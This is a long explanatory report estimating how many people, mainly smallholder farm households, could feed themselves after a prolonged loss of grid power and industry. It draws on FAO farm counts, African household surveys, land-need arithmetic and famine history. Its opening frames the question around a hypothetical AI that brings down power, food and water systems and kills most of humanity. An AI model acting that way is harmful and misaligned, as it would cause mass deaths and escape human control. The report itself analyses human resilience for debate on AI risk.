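# How many people could feed themselves without industrial inputs or grid power

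## What does it mean to feed oneself without industry?

A household feeds itself without industry when, year after year, it supplies its own water, gets its food from its own fields, animals, fishing or foraging, and needs nothing from a factory, a power station or a distant supplier. No single published figure gives the number of people who live this way, or who could if they had to. Counts of rural people and farm workers both include many people who buy most of their food.

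The number matters to an argument about artificial intelligence. Some people hold that an AI able to bring down power, food and water systems could kill most of humanity. Others reply that too many people live outside those systems for everyone to die. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, gave a version of this reply in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team's starting hypothesis was that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out. Both claims could be true, for example if six billion people died and two billion lived.

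### Loss of industry

Loss of industry is a scenario in which electricity fails worldwide for so long that factories, fuel supply and powered transport stop. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models crop yields after such a failure and lists solar storms, nuclear detonations in the upper atmosphere, pandemics and cyber-attacks as possible causes. The duration of the failure mostly matters more for food supply than its cause, although a pandemic would also kill farmers. Sunlight, rain, soil, livestock and hand tools remain, so the scenario is milder than a nuclear winter, in which crops fail for lack of light and warmth. It also excludes looting and war, which is probably optimistic.

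Some electricity would still be available if the national grid failed. Off-grid solar panels and mini-grids already serve hundreds of millions of people, according to the World Bank (2026), and a panel on a village roof would keep charging a lamp at least until the battery wore out. But fertilizer plants, refineries, waterworks and cold stores would lose their power.

### Four tests

To feed itself without industry, a household would have to meet four requirements at once, for food, water, inputs and tools.

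**Food.** The household must grow, herd, catch or gather enough food to meet its energy needs for a whole year. At 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, a common planning figure in famine relief, a family of five needs about 3.8 million kilocalories a year. Grain holds roughly 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, so a family eating only grain needs about 1.1 tonnes, plus enough to cover seed and losses to rats and mould. A farming family that harvests 700 kilograms and has no other food of its own does not feed itself. It has to buy the rest, which normally makes it a net food buyer, meaning a household that buys more food than it sells over the year.

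Someone must be able to bring drinking water home without mains pressure, an electric pump or a tanker. A spring or an open well with a bucket is enough if the water is safe to drink. A hand pump is enough for as long as someone can repair it.

People who feed themselves without industry must produce their food without industrial inputs, meaning factory-made goods such as synthetic fertilizer, pesticide, commercial seed, fuel, machines, pumps and veterinary drugs. A family that eats only its own maize may still depend on industry if it plants hybrid seed, which comes from a controlled cross and loses much of its high yield when farmers replant the harvested grain. Farmers can still grow some food without most of these inputs. A field without fertilizer still bears a crop, but the crop is smaller and may not be enough to pass the food test.

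Tools such as hoes, machetes, fishing nets and cooking pots wear out, and the household or a neighbour must be able to repair or replace them. A steel hoe is usually an industrial product, even on a farm that has never used fertilizer. After a loss of industry, scrap steel would be plentiful, for example from stranded lorries, so the shortage would more likely be of people who can forge it. This is a guess, and the official statistics discussed below don't cover it.

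A household has to pass all four tests, so the number that pass cannot exceed the smallest of the four separate counts and may be far lower. In a hypothetical district where 60 percent of households grow enough food and 70 percent have water without power, anywhere from 30 to 60 percent could pass both tests, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Counts of farms, wells and seed usually come from different surveys, so the overlap is often unknown.

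### Three periods

The answer also changes over time. Moersdorf and colleagues divide their scenario into a first year, in which farmers ration the remaining fertilizer, pesticide and fuel, and a later phase, after those stocks run out. Households need a slightly different division, because people can starve before the first harvest and because a good hoe lasts years longer than a sack of fertilizer.

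| Test | First season | While stocks and tools last | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Stores, animals or wild food must last until the next harvest | Each harvest must cover a full year, plus seed and losses | Harvests must also carry people through droughts and crop disease |
| Water | A spring, river, well or working hand pump within walking distance | Spare parts keep hand pumps going | Springs, rivers, rainwater and wells that people can dig by hand |
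| Inputs | Seed and fertilizer already on the farm | Rationed stocks, with saved seed taking over from bought seed | Manure, legumes and saved seed; no veterinary drugs |
| Tools | Nearly every farming household already has them | Repair, and parts taken from abandoned machines | Local smiths, potters and net-makers |

A household has to get through these periods in order. A family with the land and skill to farm by hand indefinitely could still die in the first season if the power failed when its grain was low and it was relying on bought food until the harvest. A family on a mechanised farm with full barns and a tank of diesel would eat well at first but get into difficulty a year or two later.

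### Why the usual statistics mislead

The latest official counts of rural people, agricultural workers, people in extreme poverty and people without electricity range from 655 million to about 3.4 billion. None of these counts is an upper or lower limit on the number of people who would pass the tests. The groups also overlap heavily, so adding the counts together would include many people more than once.

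UN estimates of the world's rural population differ by nearly two billion people depending on the definition used. UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* puts 19 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 1.6 billion, in rural areas. It also reports that 58 percent of people are urban when each country applies its own definition, which leaves 42 percent, or about 3.4 billion, as rural.

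The 19 percent comes from a grid of one-kilometre squares. UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines a "town or semi-dense area" as a cluster of squares with at least 300 inhabitants per square kilometre and at least 5,000 inhabitants in all. At that density each person has a third of a hectare on average, and such a place can be a string of farming villages. Many governments in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa classify these places as rural, so the national definitions there, though less consistent, are probably a better guide to how many people might grow their own food. A 2025 paper by Láng-Ritter and others also argued that population grids systematically undercount rural people, but UN DESA rejects the claim and attributes it to a methodological mistake.

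Even a perfect count of rural people would show only where they live, not how they get their food. Rural areas are the most common type of settlement in France, Poland and Romania, as well as in much of sub-Saharan Africa, and a French villager who shops at a supermarket counts the same as a Malawian who eats from her own field.

Agricultural employment seems a closer measure. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that 916 million people worked in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2023, or 26.1 percent of all employment. Some of them are loggers, or wage labourers on rubber and coffee estates who buy their meals. The figure also counts only workers, not the people they feed. For instance, Our World in Data's *Number of people employed in agriculture* (2026) notes that the International Labour Organization's modelled series covers only people aged 15 and over, which excludes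 a farmer's small children.

Employment figures can also leave out subsistence farmers, the group that matters most here. In 2013 the international conference that sets labour statistics standards restricted employment to work for pay or profit. The World Bank's *Working hard and not being counted?* explains that farming only or mainly for one's own family has since been classed separately, as "own-use production work". *Who Is Employed?*, an analysis of household surveys from sub-Saharan Africa, found that in some places 70 to 80 percent of farmers produce only or mainly for their families, so the new standard would not count their farming as employment.

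National practice varies, which makes the size of the gap hard to judge. South Africa left own-use producers out of its labour statistics even before 2013, according to *Evidence from Sub-Saharan Africa on Redefining Employment*, and other countries may have switched without anyone marking the change in the international data. Even a single farm is hard to classify, because the classification depends on where the farmer intends the output to go. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Measuring Participation in Own Use Production* points out that census-takers must ask farmers to predict whether they will eat or sell a crop that may still be in the ground.

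Extreme poverty is a limited guide to how many people could feed themselves without industry, because the poverty line measures how much a person has to live on, not where their food comes from. The World Bank (2026), in its September update, estimated that 824 million people, 10.1 percent of the world, lived on less than $3.00 a day in 2024, adjusted for price differences between countries. For 2026, the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) gives 811 million. Many of these people are peasants living off their land. However, Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, associates life below the line with unmet basic needs such as food and shelter. A family that goes short while markets and aid still work would not obviously be able to feed itself without them.

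Not all of the very poor have land. The same World Bank report describes human capital, in effect the ability to work, as the only productive asset that nearly all poor households have. Some of the very poor live in towns. The World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025) puts the urban poverty rate at about 6 percent. Applied to the 4.8 billion people whom national definitions class as urban, that rate would mean somewhat under 300 million people, though this is a rough estimate that combines two sources. Conversely, a smallholder, a farmer with usually under 2 hectares, may live on well above $3.00 a day and eat mostly from the farm.

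That leaves electricity, the most obvious input to consider because the scenario begins with a power failure. *Tracking SDG 7*, the yearly report by the IEA, IRENA, UNSD, World Bank and WHO on progress toward the UN's energy goal, counts 655 million people without electricity in 2024, 563 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. These people would lose no lighting or refrigeration of their own, but they could still lose their food. In sub-Saharan Africa, 447 million of them are rural, which leaves about 116 million in towns and cities, where most people buy what they eat. Lack of electricity is largely a sign of low income, since only 22 percent of unconnected households worldwide earn enough to pay for a basic monthly supply.

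Excluding everyone who has electricity would be a larger error in the other direction. Some 85 percent of rural people now have it, or roughly 2.9 billion by national definitions of rural. Many of them farm, and some grow everything they eat. The number of people without power fell by about 300 million between 2015 and 2024, and Central and Southern Asia's share of people without power fell from 36 percent in 2010 to 3 percent now. These people did not lose their fields when they were connected. Connection may change a farm over time, especially where an electric pump takes over the irrigation, but in that case the pump matters rather than the connection itself. The same report also warns that many connected households have poor or unreliable service, so they already have some practice at managing without it.

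Cooking fuel might be a slightly better hint, since a family that lives on its own grain has to cook it. About 2.0 billion people cook mainly with polluting fuels, 1.5 billion of them in rural areas. These fuels include wood, which can come from the household's own land, but also kerosene and coal, which have to come from elsewhere.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

"How many people could feed themselves?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may differ by billions.

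One reading is the number of people who feed themselves now, in households that would pass the four tests with their current land, skills and tools. This is the most cautious reading and the easiest to connect to surveys. It is still not a count of survivors, because some of these households would lose a harvest to drought or their stores to hungry neighbours.

Another possible count is the number of people who could learn to feed themselves without industry. This includes net food buyers with spare land who could plant more cassava, factory workers whose parents still farm and perhaps accountants with allotments. They may be stopped by a lack of resources rather than a lack of skill. A beginner needs land, seed, tools, someone to copy and enough food to last the months until the first harvest, but a loss of industry cuts off the usual food supply immediately. The size of this group therefore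 depends heavily on how much food is stored, who controls it and when in the farming year the power fails.

Carrying capacity is the largest population that a given way of producing food could support. It depends on land, climate and technique, not on how many people currently know how to farm. In the model of Moersdorf and colleagues, yields per hectare of maize, rice, soybean and wheat fall by 35 to 48 percent once stocks run out. The remaining yield could feed billions if people planted as much land as they do now, but people with hoes cannot plant as many hectares as people with tractors. Without ships, a surplus in Iowa would also not reach Lagos. The carrying capacity of farming without industry could thus be several times the number of people who survive the first two years, which would leave room for the population to grow for generations.

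## How many people live on small farms?

Around two billion people live on farms smaller than 2 hectares. Agricultural censuses mostly count farms rather than the people on them, so this figure is the number of farms multiplied by a guess at how many people live on each.

*The State of Food and Agriculture 2025*, the yearly report of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), puts the number of farms worldwide at about 571 million. Nearly 500 million of them, around 85 percent, are smaller than 2 hectares (a hectare is 100 metres by 100 metres), and together they occupy only 9 percent of the world's agricultural land. *Land at the crossroads of global challenges*, part of the same report, says that 72.6 percent of all farms are smaller than 1 hectare, based on the latest national figures, which FAO has not yet projected forward to 2025.

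More than half of the world's farms are in India, which has about 168 million (29.4 percent), and China, which has about 149 million (26.2 percent). Another 15.5 percent are in the 27 countries of sub-Saharan Africa for which FAO has figures. The world total therefore depends heavily on the Indian and Chinese numbers. A 10 percent error in the Chinese figure would be nearly nine times the total number of farms in the United States and Canada.

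### How FAO counts farms

Most of the figures come from national agricultural censuses, which usually publish a table of how many farms fall in each size band, such as half a hectare to one hectare. The bands differ between countries, so FAO's researchers fit a curve to each country's table to estimate how many farms are under 2 hectares, even where no band ends there. They use a generalized Pareto curve, which is flexible and suits land because a few owners hold most of it. Household surveys fill some of the gaps where censuses are scarce, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa. The database draws on 593 censuses and 32 surveys, and has detailed figures from 2006 or later for 131 countries and territories.

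The last step projects each country's number of farms forward to 2025, using a model of what drives that number, such as income, population and available land. This changes some countries' counts a great deal. FAO's country table lists 209.5 million Chinese farms in the 2016 census but only 149.5 million in the smoothed projection for 2025. India's count rises from 146 million to 168 million. Nigeria's falls from 40.2 million in 2022 to 17.4 million in 2025, which cannot be a real change, so at least one of the two figures must be badly wrong. For Rwanda, the table gives 16,003 farms in 2013, which looks like the size of a survey sample rather than a national count, and the projection replaces it with a far more believable 1.2 million.

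Many of the censuses are also old. The figures for Egypt, Pakistan and Mozambique date from 2010, and FAO (2025) has data from only 66 countries for the most recent round of censuses. The table has no entry for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Sudan, Afghanistan or Ukraine, and the first four have large populations of small farmers.

Earlier counts gave similar totals, partly by accident. A 2014 FAO report gave 570 million farms, according to FAO's *Small family farmers produce a third of the world’s food*. The study behind that number, published in a journal in 2016, used agricultural censuses, and Our World in Data's *Number of farms* (2016) dates its data to between 1987 and 2005. *Farms, family farms, farmland distribution and farm labour*, by Lowder, Sánchez Cantillo and Bertini, later raised the count to more than 608 million. The 570 million figure rests on old censuses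 and the 571 million figure on newer ones that FAO adjusted downwards in its projection, so their similarity doesn't show that the number of farms has held steady. The adjustment for China alone removes 60 million farms, more than the gap between 608 million and 571 million.

FAO's publications give slightly different totals for the number of farms. The national figures add up to 582 million before projection, while an FAO news item about the 2025 report gives 579 million. The difference hardly matters here because the uncertainty about household size is much larger.

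### From farms to people

The simplest estimate multiplies 500 million small farms by four or five people each, which gives 2.0 to 2.5 billion. Published figures tend to fall between two and three billion, and many of them probably come from some version of this calculation. Three billion would require six people per farm, which seems too many when a quarter of the farms are in China, where households are small. An estimate could also get close to three billion by including farms of every size, since 571 million farms with five people each would hold 2.9 billion.

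Household size varies widely by region, so the table below uses a separate size for each. Rural households are small in China, after decades of birth limits and migration to the cities, and much larger in Africa. The farm numbers come from FAO, but the household sizes are assumed round numbers.

| Region | Farms in 2025 (millions) | Assumed people per farm | People on farms (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
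| China | 149 | 3 | 450 |
| India | 168 | 4.5 | 750 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (27 countries) | 89 | 5.5 | 490 |
| Everywhere else | 165 | 4 | 660 |
| Total | 571 | 4.1 | 2,350 |

This total covers farms of every size. If 85 percent of these people live on farms under 2 hectares, in line with the share of farms that size, then 2.0 billion people live on small farms. If the average household in every region had half a person more or less, the result would be about 2.25 or 1.75 billion.

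Some other possible errors are nearly as large. Using the census count for China instead of the projection would raise the total for all farms by about 180 million people. The same change for Nigeria would add around 125 million. The missing countries together would add more people, perhaps over 100 million.

Other errors make the estimate too high. Many members of Chinese farm households work in cities and come home for holidays. Some "farms" are closer to vegetable plots. The projection includes 17 million farms in Russia, with a median size of 0.1 hectares, so the table's assumption of four people per farm wrongly implies that 68 million Russians, almost half the country, live on farms.

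These errors partly cancel, and a range of about 1.7 to 2.4 billion people on small farms seems reasonable. The midpoint is about a quarter of humanity and roughly 60 percent of the people classed as rural under national definitions. The range includes many people who buy much of their food.

### How much of the world's food do small farms grow?

Estimates of small farms' share of the world's food range from 16 percent to about 70 percent. The higher figure comes from ETC Group, a campaign organisation, and is for "peasants", a category that also includes herders, fishers and city gardeners.

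Claims that small farms alone produce 70 or 80 percent of the world's food often come from confusing small farms with family farms. FAO's 2014 report found that nine out of ten farms were family farms and that these produced around 80 percent of the world's food. A family farm is any farm that a family runs, even one with a thousand hectares of wheat and three combine harvesters. Our World in Data (2021) argued that writers had used the two terms interchangeably, and that smallholders produce about a third of the world's food. Even FAO's article on the 2021 research, which was meant to clear up the confusion, refers to 608 million family farms, although Lowder and colleagues gave that number as the count of all farms.

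Two studies support the figure of about a third. Ricciardi and others (2018) estimated that farms under 2 hectares grow 28 to 31 percent of crops and supply 30 to 34 percent of food, according to *Who Owns The Farmland?* in Thin Ink, a journalist's newsletter. The share of food is higher than the share of crops because larger farms send more of their harvest to animal feed and processing. Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini (2021) estimated 35 percent.

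FAO's 2025 figure is less than half of that. Farms under 2 hectares supply 16 percent of the dietary energy from crops, 12 percent of the protein and 9 percent of the fat. The new estimate improves on earlier ones by using direct measurements of production from 77 national censuses and surveys. FAO says its result is lower because earlier work covered Africa and eastern and south-eastern Asia too thinly and had related problems of method.

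But the new data are also sparse in Asia. The 77 countries include India, but only Cambodia, Mongolia and Viet Nam from eastern and south-eastern Asia. China, Indonesia and Bangladesh, which together have about a third of the world's farms, are missing. The 77 countries contain 54 percent of the world's cropland, so the 16 percent is better read as a figure for those countries than for the world.

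Including China could raise the small-farm share considerably. FAO's press release on the 2021 study, as reprinted in Spiked Media's *Small farms produce a third of the world’s food*, put the smallholder share there as high as 80 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that China's harvest would add a quarter to the dietary energy grown in the 77 countries. For every 100 units grown in those countries, small farms grow 16. China would add 25 units, 20 of them from small farms, so the combined share would be 36 out of 125, or 29 percent, which is close to the older estimates. Russia, Canada, Australia and Argentina are also missing, and including them would make the increase smaller because they have many very large farms.

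There are other reasonable objections to the 16 percent figure. It leaves out livestock and fish. It measures energy, which gives little weight to vegetables, fruit and spices, crops in which small farms do comparatively well. It also counts crops fed to animals the same as crops eaten by people. Animals eat 18.5 percent of the crop energy grown in the 77 countries. Even if none of that feed came from small farms, excluding it would raise their share only from 16 to about 20 percent. Excluding biofuel crops as well would raise it a little further.

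The older estimates have problems too. The same press release gave smallholders in Nigeria a share in the low single digits, which is hard to believe because half of Nigerian farms are smaller than 0.8 hectares and the average is 1.4, according to FAO's country table. Small farms seem most likely to produce between a fifth and a third of the world's food, but a good dataset that included China could easily change this estimate.

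The share of the world's food that small farms produce matters less to who could eat without industry than the dispute over it suggests. If every large farm stopped producing, that share would rise to 100 percent even though small farms grew no more food than before. Where the food grows matters more. FAO finds that farms under 5 hectares produce most of the crops in sub-Saharan Africa and in southern, eastern and south-eastern Asia, so a large part of the food there already grows close to the people who eat it.

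Even these regions rely partly on distant large farms. Farms of up to 2 hectares produce a smaller share of what people eat than of what the region grows. The gap is 7 percentage points in south-eastern Asia, 6 in sub-Saharan Africa and 3 in southern Asia. It is filled by imported grain and oil crops from much larger farms, and those imports would end without powered shipping.

High-income countries also depend on food from small farms. *Small farms contribute a third of the food consumed in high-income nations* (2026) combines production by farm size with trade data for 198 countries. Its smallest class covers farms of up to about 2 hectares, but the "small farms" in the title may include larger ones. After a loss of industry, some of the food that small farms now export would stay in the country where it was grown, though crops such as coffee and vanilla couldn't sustain a family.

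### Where the 2-hectare line falls

The 2-hectare limit is convenient for statisticians, but it ignores rainfall, soil and irrigation. An irrigated hectare that produces two rice crops a year counts the same as a dry one that produces a single crop of millet. The median farm is 3.5 hectares in Mali and 2.5 in Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire, so most farmers in these countries are not smallholders by this definition, even if they are poor and work with hand tools. Together with Niger and Senegal, these countries have about 10 million farms, at least half of them at or above the limit. At 5.5 people per farm, the definition leaves out about 28 million people.

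About 14 percent of the world's farms have between 2 and 50 hectares, and fewer than 1 percent are larger. Most of the roughly 350 million people on farms above 2 hectares therefore live on medium-sized farms. Many of them may be better able to feed themselves than smallholders because they have more land. An estimate of potential survivors that counted only people on farms of up to 2 hectares would leave them out.

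All of these numbers are likely to shrink. FAO cites a projection that the number of farms will halve by the end of the century, although it will rise in sub-Saharan Africa. Nanjing Institute of Geography and Limnology's *Global Average Farm Size May Triple by 2100 Amid Rural Population Decline* (2025) reports a study that implies an even steeper fall, since tripling the average size on the same land would leave a third as many farms. In the same study, the average farm shrank by 15 percent between 1970 and 2000 and then grew by 14 percent by 2020, so the shift to larger farms may already have begun. If the number of farms halved and households stayed the same size, just under 1.2 billion people would live on farms of any size in 2100, with a larger proportion of them in Africa. Far fewer people would therefore have land and practice at farming it if industry were lost late in the century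 than if it were lost this decade.

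## Do small farmers grow enough to feed themselves?

Most small farmers do not live entirely on their own harvest. In a large African study, about one farm household in five ate enough of its own crops to meet its calorie needs. More households could do so, because many sell grain they could have eaten. In some countries, the share that could feed themselves may be close to half. Most of the good surveys cover Africa, but most of the world's small farms are in Asia.

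### How a farm family comes to buy food

The simplest reason some small farmers don't grow enough to feed themselves is that they have too little land. When parents divide a farm among several children, each child's household may have to buy grain even if the original farm produced a surplus.

Debt can turn a family that grows almost enough grain into a buyer. Loans and school fees often fall due around harvest, when many farmers are selling and prices are low. The family sells part of its crop to pay them, runs out some months later and buys grain at a higher price. *The importance and determinants of purchases in rural food consumption in Africa* (Dzanku, Liverpool-Tasie and Reardon, 2024) traces the idea of these "forced sales" through decades of research but doesn't test it.

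Suppose a family sells 300 kilograms of maize after the harvest at 20 cents a kilogram, then buys 200 kilograms six months later at 35 cents. It earned 60 dollars and spent 70, so a survey that measures food in money would count it as a net food buyer, even though it grew more maize than it ate.

Other families buy food because they have wages or a small business. Non-farm work brings in 43 percent of rural household income in the seven countries that Dzanku and colleagues studied. Growing less food and buying more can make sense for a household with a carpenter or a shopkeeper.

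Rural households in Ethiopia grew 58 percent of their calories and bought the other 42 percent over the year from July 2010 to June 2011. *Rural food security, subsistence agriculture, and seasonality* (Sibhatu and Qaim, 2017) reports these figures from a nationally representative survey of 10,322 rural households, with data collected in every month of that year. In most of the country, the main harvest comes between September and November, and the lean season, when stores run low before the next harvest, lasts from about April to August. Households grew 65 percent of their calories in December but only 44 percent in June.

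Total intake varied less than the home-grown share because families bought more food as their stores shrank. It was lowest in July, at 2,350 kilocalories per person per day, compared with a yearly average of 2,559. Earnings from outside the farm paid for most of those purchases between June and August. If shops and wages disappeared in June, a household eating its own food at the July rate would get only about 1,000 kilocalories per person per day, and its stores would still be shrinking.

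### What household surveys found

For *Drivers of household food availability in sub-Saharan Africa based on big data* (2016), Frelat, Lopez-Ridaura and colleagues combined surveys of 13,567 farm households at 93 sites in 17 African countries. They added up the energy in the food each household grew and ate and in the staple food it could have bought with its income. They compared this total with the household's energy need, set at 2,500 kilocalories a day for an adult man and less for women and children.

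For almost 80 percent of households, the crops they grew and ate did not cover their needs. Even counting all the food they could have bought, 37 percent of households fell short. Surveyors chose households at random within each site, but development projects had chosen the sites, so the sample doesn't represent the whole continent.

The 80 percent figure overstates how many families are unable to feed themselves, because it leaves out the food they sold. About 83 percent of households sold some of their crops, many before meeting their own needs. The typical household ate about 1,500 kilocalories of its own food crops a day per adult man or equivalent. Food crop sales made up roughly 20 percent of a typical total of 4,000 kilocalories, or about 800. A family that kept this food would have around 2,300, slightly less than it needs. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with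 an average share, but it suggests that a large minority of families could feed themselves if they stopped selling food.

Livestock would help less than the same accounts imply. Animals provided about 20 percent of potential food energy, but much of that was the value of animals and milk exchanged for grain. Households can usually trade a goat for maize that contains far more energy than the goat's meat, but they would lose that advantage without a grain market.

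Dzanku and colleagues found even heavier reliance on purchases in nearly 65,000 observations of rural households from national surveys, mostly between 2010 and 2020. Households bought 58 percent of their food by value, ranging from 39 percent in Ethiopia to 72 percent in Nigeria. Measuring by value somewhat exaggerates this dependence, because meat and cooking oil cost more per calorie than grain. But households bought 51 percent of their cereals, which are usually the cheapest source of calories.

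Dependence on bought food is also growing in some of the poorest countries. The bought share of cereals rose from 20 to 32 percent in rural Ethiopia between 2012 and 2019, and from 28 to 44 percent in Malawi between 2011 and 2019. Older surveys may therefore make farmers look more self-reliant than they are now. *Harmonized food consumption dataset by food category and acquisition source* (Nnaji, Alia and colleagues, 2026) reports a bought share of about 75 percent across 16 African countries, but it includes city households, so it is weak evidence about farmers.

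Evidence from Asia and Latin America is harder to use. *Food Sourcing and Diets*, a study of 45 low- and middle-income countries, records how many of nine food groups a household buys or grows, not how many calories each source supplies. Among the poorest third of rural households, home production supplied 15 percent of the food groups eaten in India, 10 percent in Mexico and 37 percent in Indonesia, compared with 56 percent in Ethiopia. An Indian family that grew all its rice and bought everything else would appear to depend heavily on the market, although its own field supplied most of its calories.

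### Net buyers by region

*Are Low Food Prices Pro-Poor?* (Aksoy and Isik-Dikmelik, 2008), a World Bank study of nine low-income countries, provides a better comparison between regions. It compares the value of the staple foods each household bought and sold. The table gives the share of rural households that were not net sellers. Nearly all of these were presumably net buyers. The regional averages weight each country equally.

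| Region | Rural net buyers by country | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ethiopia 73%, Zambia 70%, Madagascar 62% | 69% |
| Asia | Bangladesh 77%, Cambodia 56%, Vietnam 52% | 62% |
| Latin America | Peru 85%, Bolivia 75%, Nicaragua 61% | 74% |

These households include teachers, traders and landless labourers. Aksoy and Isik-Dikmelik found that half of the rural net buyers earned most of their income from wages or business rather than farming. Rural households therefore divide into three groups of similar size: net sellers, net buyers who are mainly farmers, and other net buyers. If nearly all the net sellers farm, about half of farming households sell more staple food than they buy.

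Almost half of all net buyers bought only slightly more food than they sold, so a rise in food prices would not affect them much. In Vietnam, 21 percent of all households switched between net buying and net selling from 1993 to 1998, and more became net buyers than net sellers, even though the country's food output grew. A survey of a single year will therefore count some families as self-sufficient that could no longer feed themselves a year or two later.

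A fifth of households in the African study ate enough of their own crops, and about half of farming households in the World Bank study were net sellers. If those shares held for the roughly two billion people on small farms, between 400 million and one billion of them would grow enough staple food in an ordinary year. This estimate could easily be wrong, because the World Bank surveys date from 1998 to 2003 and include farms of every size, and neither study covers India or China, which have more than half the world's farms.

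### How much land a family needs

Arithmetic gives a rough check on these surveys. A family of five that eats only maize needs about 1.1 tonnes a year, as in the food test. If insects, rats and mould destroy 15 percent of the stored grain, the family must harvest about 1.29 tonnes. At a yield of 1.5 tonnes per hectare, which is plausible for an African smallholder, the family needs 0.86 hectares, plus a little more to grow seed.

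Nearly three quarters of the world's farms are smaller than 1 hectare, so most farms probably fall short of 0.86. This doesn't mean that most farm families would starve. The land requirement depends heavily on yield and family size:

| Household | Maize yield per hectare | Land needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, poor harvest | 1.0 tonne | 1.29 hectares |
| Five people, base case | 1.5 tonnes | 0.86 hectares |
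| Five people, good harvest | 3.0 tonnes | 0.43 hectares |
| Three people, high-input farm | 6.0 tonnes | 0.13 hectares |

The last row resembles many Chinese farms, where about a tenth of a hectare can feed a small household as long as fertilizer is available. Small farms in Asia may therefore be more likely to feed their households than African farms of the same size, at least until their inputs run out.

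In the base case, a person needs 0.17 hectares to feed themselves. Average farmland per person is about 0.2 hectares in rural Nigeria and Uganda, 0.3 in Ethiopia and Tanzania and 0.4 in Malawi, according to Dzanku and colleagues. All of these averages are above 0.17 hectares, but Nigeria's and Uganda's only narrowly. A few large farms raise the average, so a typical family has less land per person, and some of that land may be fallow or used for coffee or a house. In Niger the average is 2.0 hectares per person, but the land is so dry that rural households still buy 70 percent of their food by value.

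Extra land also adds less food than calculations based on a constant yield predict. Frelat and colleagues found that output per hectare fell as farm size increased, and that food availability stopped rising at around 3 hectares of cropland. One likely reason is that a family can weed only a limited area with hoes.

A diet of maize alone would also make people ill. Maize protein is low in lysine, an amino acid that the body cannot make, so the around 54 grams of protein in a daily 600 grams of maize is less adequate than it sounds. Maize contains little usable niacin unless the cook treats it with lime or ash, and people who eat almost nothing else can develop pellagra, a disease that causes skin sores, diarrhoea and dementia. Maize also lacks vitamins C and B12. Beans, greens, fruit and some milk or fish would fill most of these gaps, but producing them takes extra labour and more land than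 the 0.86 hectares, unless the family plants beans and pumpkins between the maize rows.

Rural families now get much of the variety in their diets from shops and markets. Sibhatu and Qaim found that purchases supplied over 80 percent of the diversity in rural Ethiopian diets, measured by the number of food groups. A family could survive for a long time without most of that variety, though children and pregnant women would suffer first.

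### Dividing the small-farm harvest among the people on small farms

Estimating from the world's total harvest gives a more hopeful answer. The world harvests nearly 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year, or about 3,400 kilocalories a day for each of 8.2 billion people. Oil crops, sugar, roots, pulses and other crops bring the total to very roughly 5,500. If small farms grow 16 percent of this, which is FAO's low estimate, they produce 880 kilocalories a day for every person in the world.

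Only about a quarter of the world's people live on small farms, so their harvest comes to about 3,600 kilocalories per person per day, or 3,100 after losing 15 percent in storage. If 2.4 billion people live on these farms instead of 2.0 billion, the figure after losses would still be about 2,550. If small farms grow 30 percent of the total, as older studies suggest, the harvest per resident nearly doubles.

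Smallholders as a group thus seem to grow more than the 2,100 kilocalories a day that each person needs. But output varies widely between farms. A Vietnamese family with 1.5 irrigated hectares may harvest several times what it eats, while a Rwandan family with a fifth of a hectare grows too little. Without ships, the Vietnamese surplus would not reach Rwanda. The total also includes sugar, palm fruit and animal feed, which a family could not just eat in place of grain. Current yields also depend partly on fertilizer, so the surplus would shrink after a loss of industry.

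Local sharing would therefore matter a great deal. If half the farms in a district had a surplus and half had a deficit, only the surplus farms would pass the food test on their own, but everyone might have enough to eat if those farms gave or lent grain to the others.

### Why people who produce food die in famines

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they lose their entitlement to food, which is their ability to get it through their own crops, trade, wages or public support. A famine can therefore occur without a large fall in the food supply, and food producers are not necessarily the last to starve.

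Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years. Rice prices rose much faster than rural wages, and landless farm labourers and fishermen were among the worst hit. Peasants and sharecroppers, who kept some of the rice they grew, fared better. Critics think Sen overestimated the harvest, but a smaller harvest would not change which groups suffered most.

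The Bengal famine partly supports the belief that growing food protects people from hunger. Having their own store of rice protected people, but working in agriculture or fishing did not. After a loss of industry, cotton growers would be in a similar position to Bengali fishermen, whose catch no longer bought enough grain. So would tea estate workers and the large share of rural people who live on wages.

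Farmers who grow enough to feed themselves can still starve if someone takes their crop. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), by the economists Meng, Qian and Yared. The government took grain from the villages to feed the cities and to export. Meng, Qian and Yared found that death rates were higher in rural areas that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years. They blamed a procurement system that could not adjust when a region's harvest fell below expectations.

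A government without lorries or telephones would struggle to collect grain on that scale from remote villages, but soldiers and hungry townspeople could still walk to farms near cities. Estimates that leave out looting and requisition are therefore most likely to be too high for the farms closest to large towns.

Hunger is also more common in the countryside than in cities in ordinary years. In recent editions of the UN's yearly hunger report, about a third of rural adults were moderately or severely food insecure, compared with about a quarter of adults in cities. In the Ethiopian survey, 12 percent of rural households consumed less than 1,500 kilocalories per person per day, and another 41 percent consumed between 1,500 and 2,500. The hungriest households produced a smaller share of their own calories than the well-fed ones did. Sibhatu and Qaim suspected that the hungriest households had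 the smallest farms, but the survey did not record farm size.

### Net buyers who could feed themselves

Families may buy food even when they could grow it. Frelat and colleagues concluded from how much produce households sold that most do not aim for self-sufficiency. In Nigeria, rural households with above-average farmland per person still bought 65 percent of their food by value, only 10 percentage points less than those with less land. In Niger, households that sold a larger share of their output bought 88 percent of their food, compared with 69 percent for the others.

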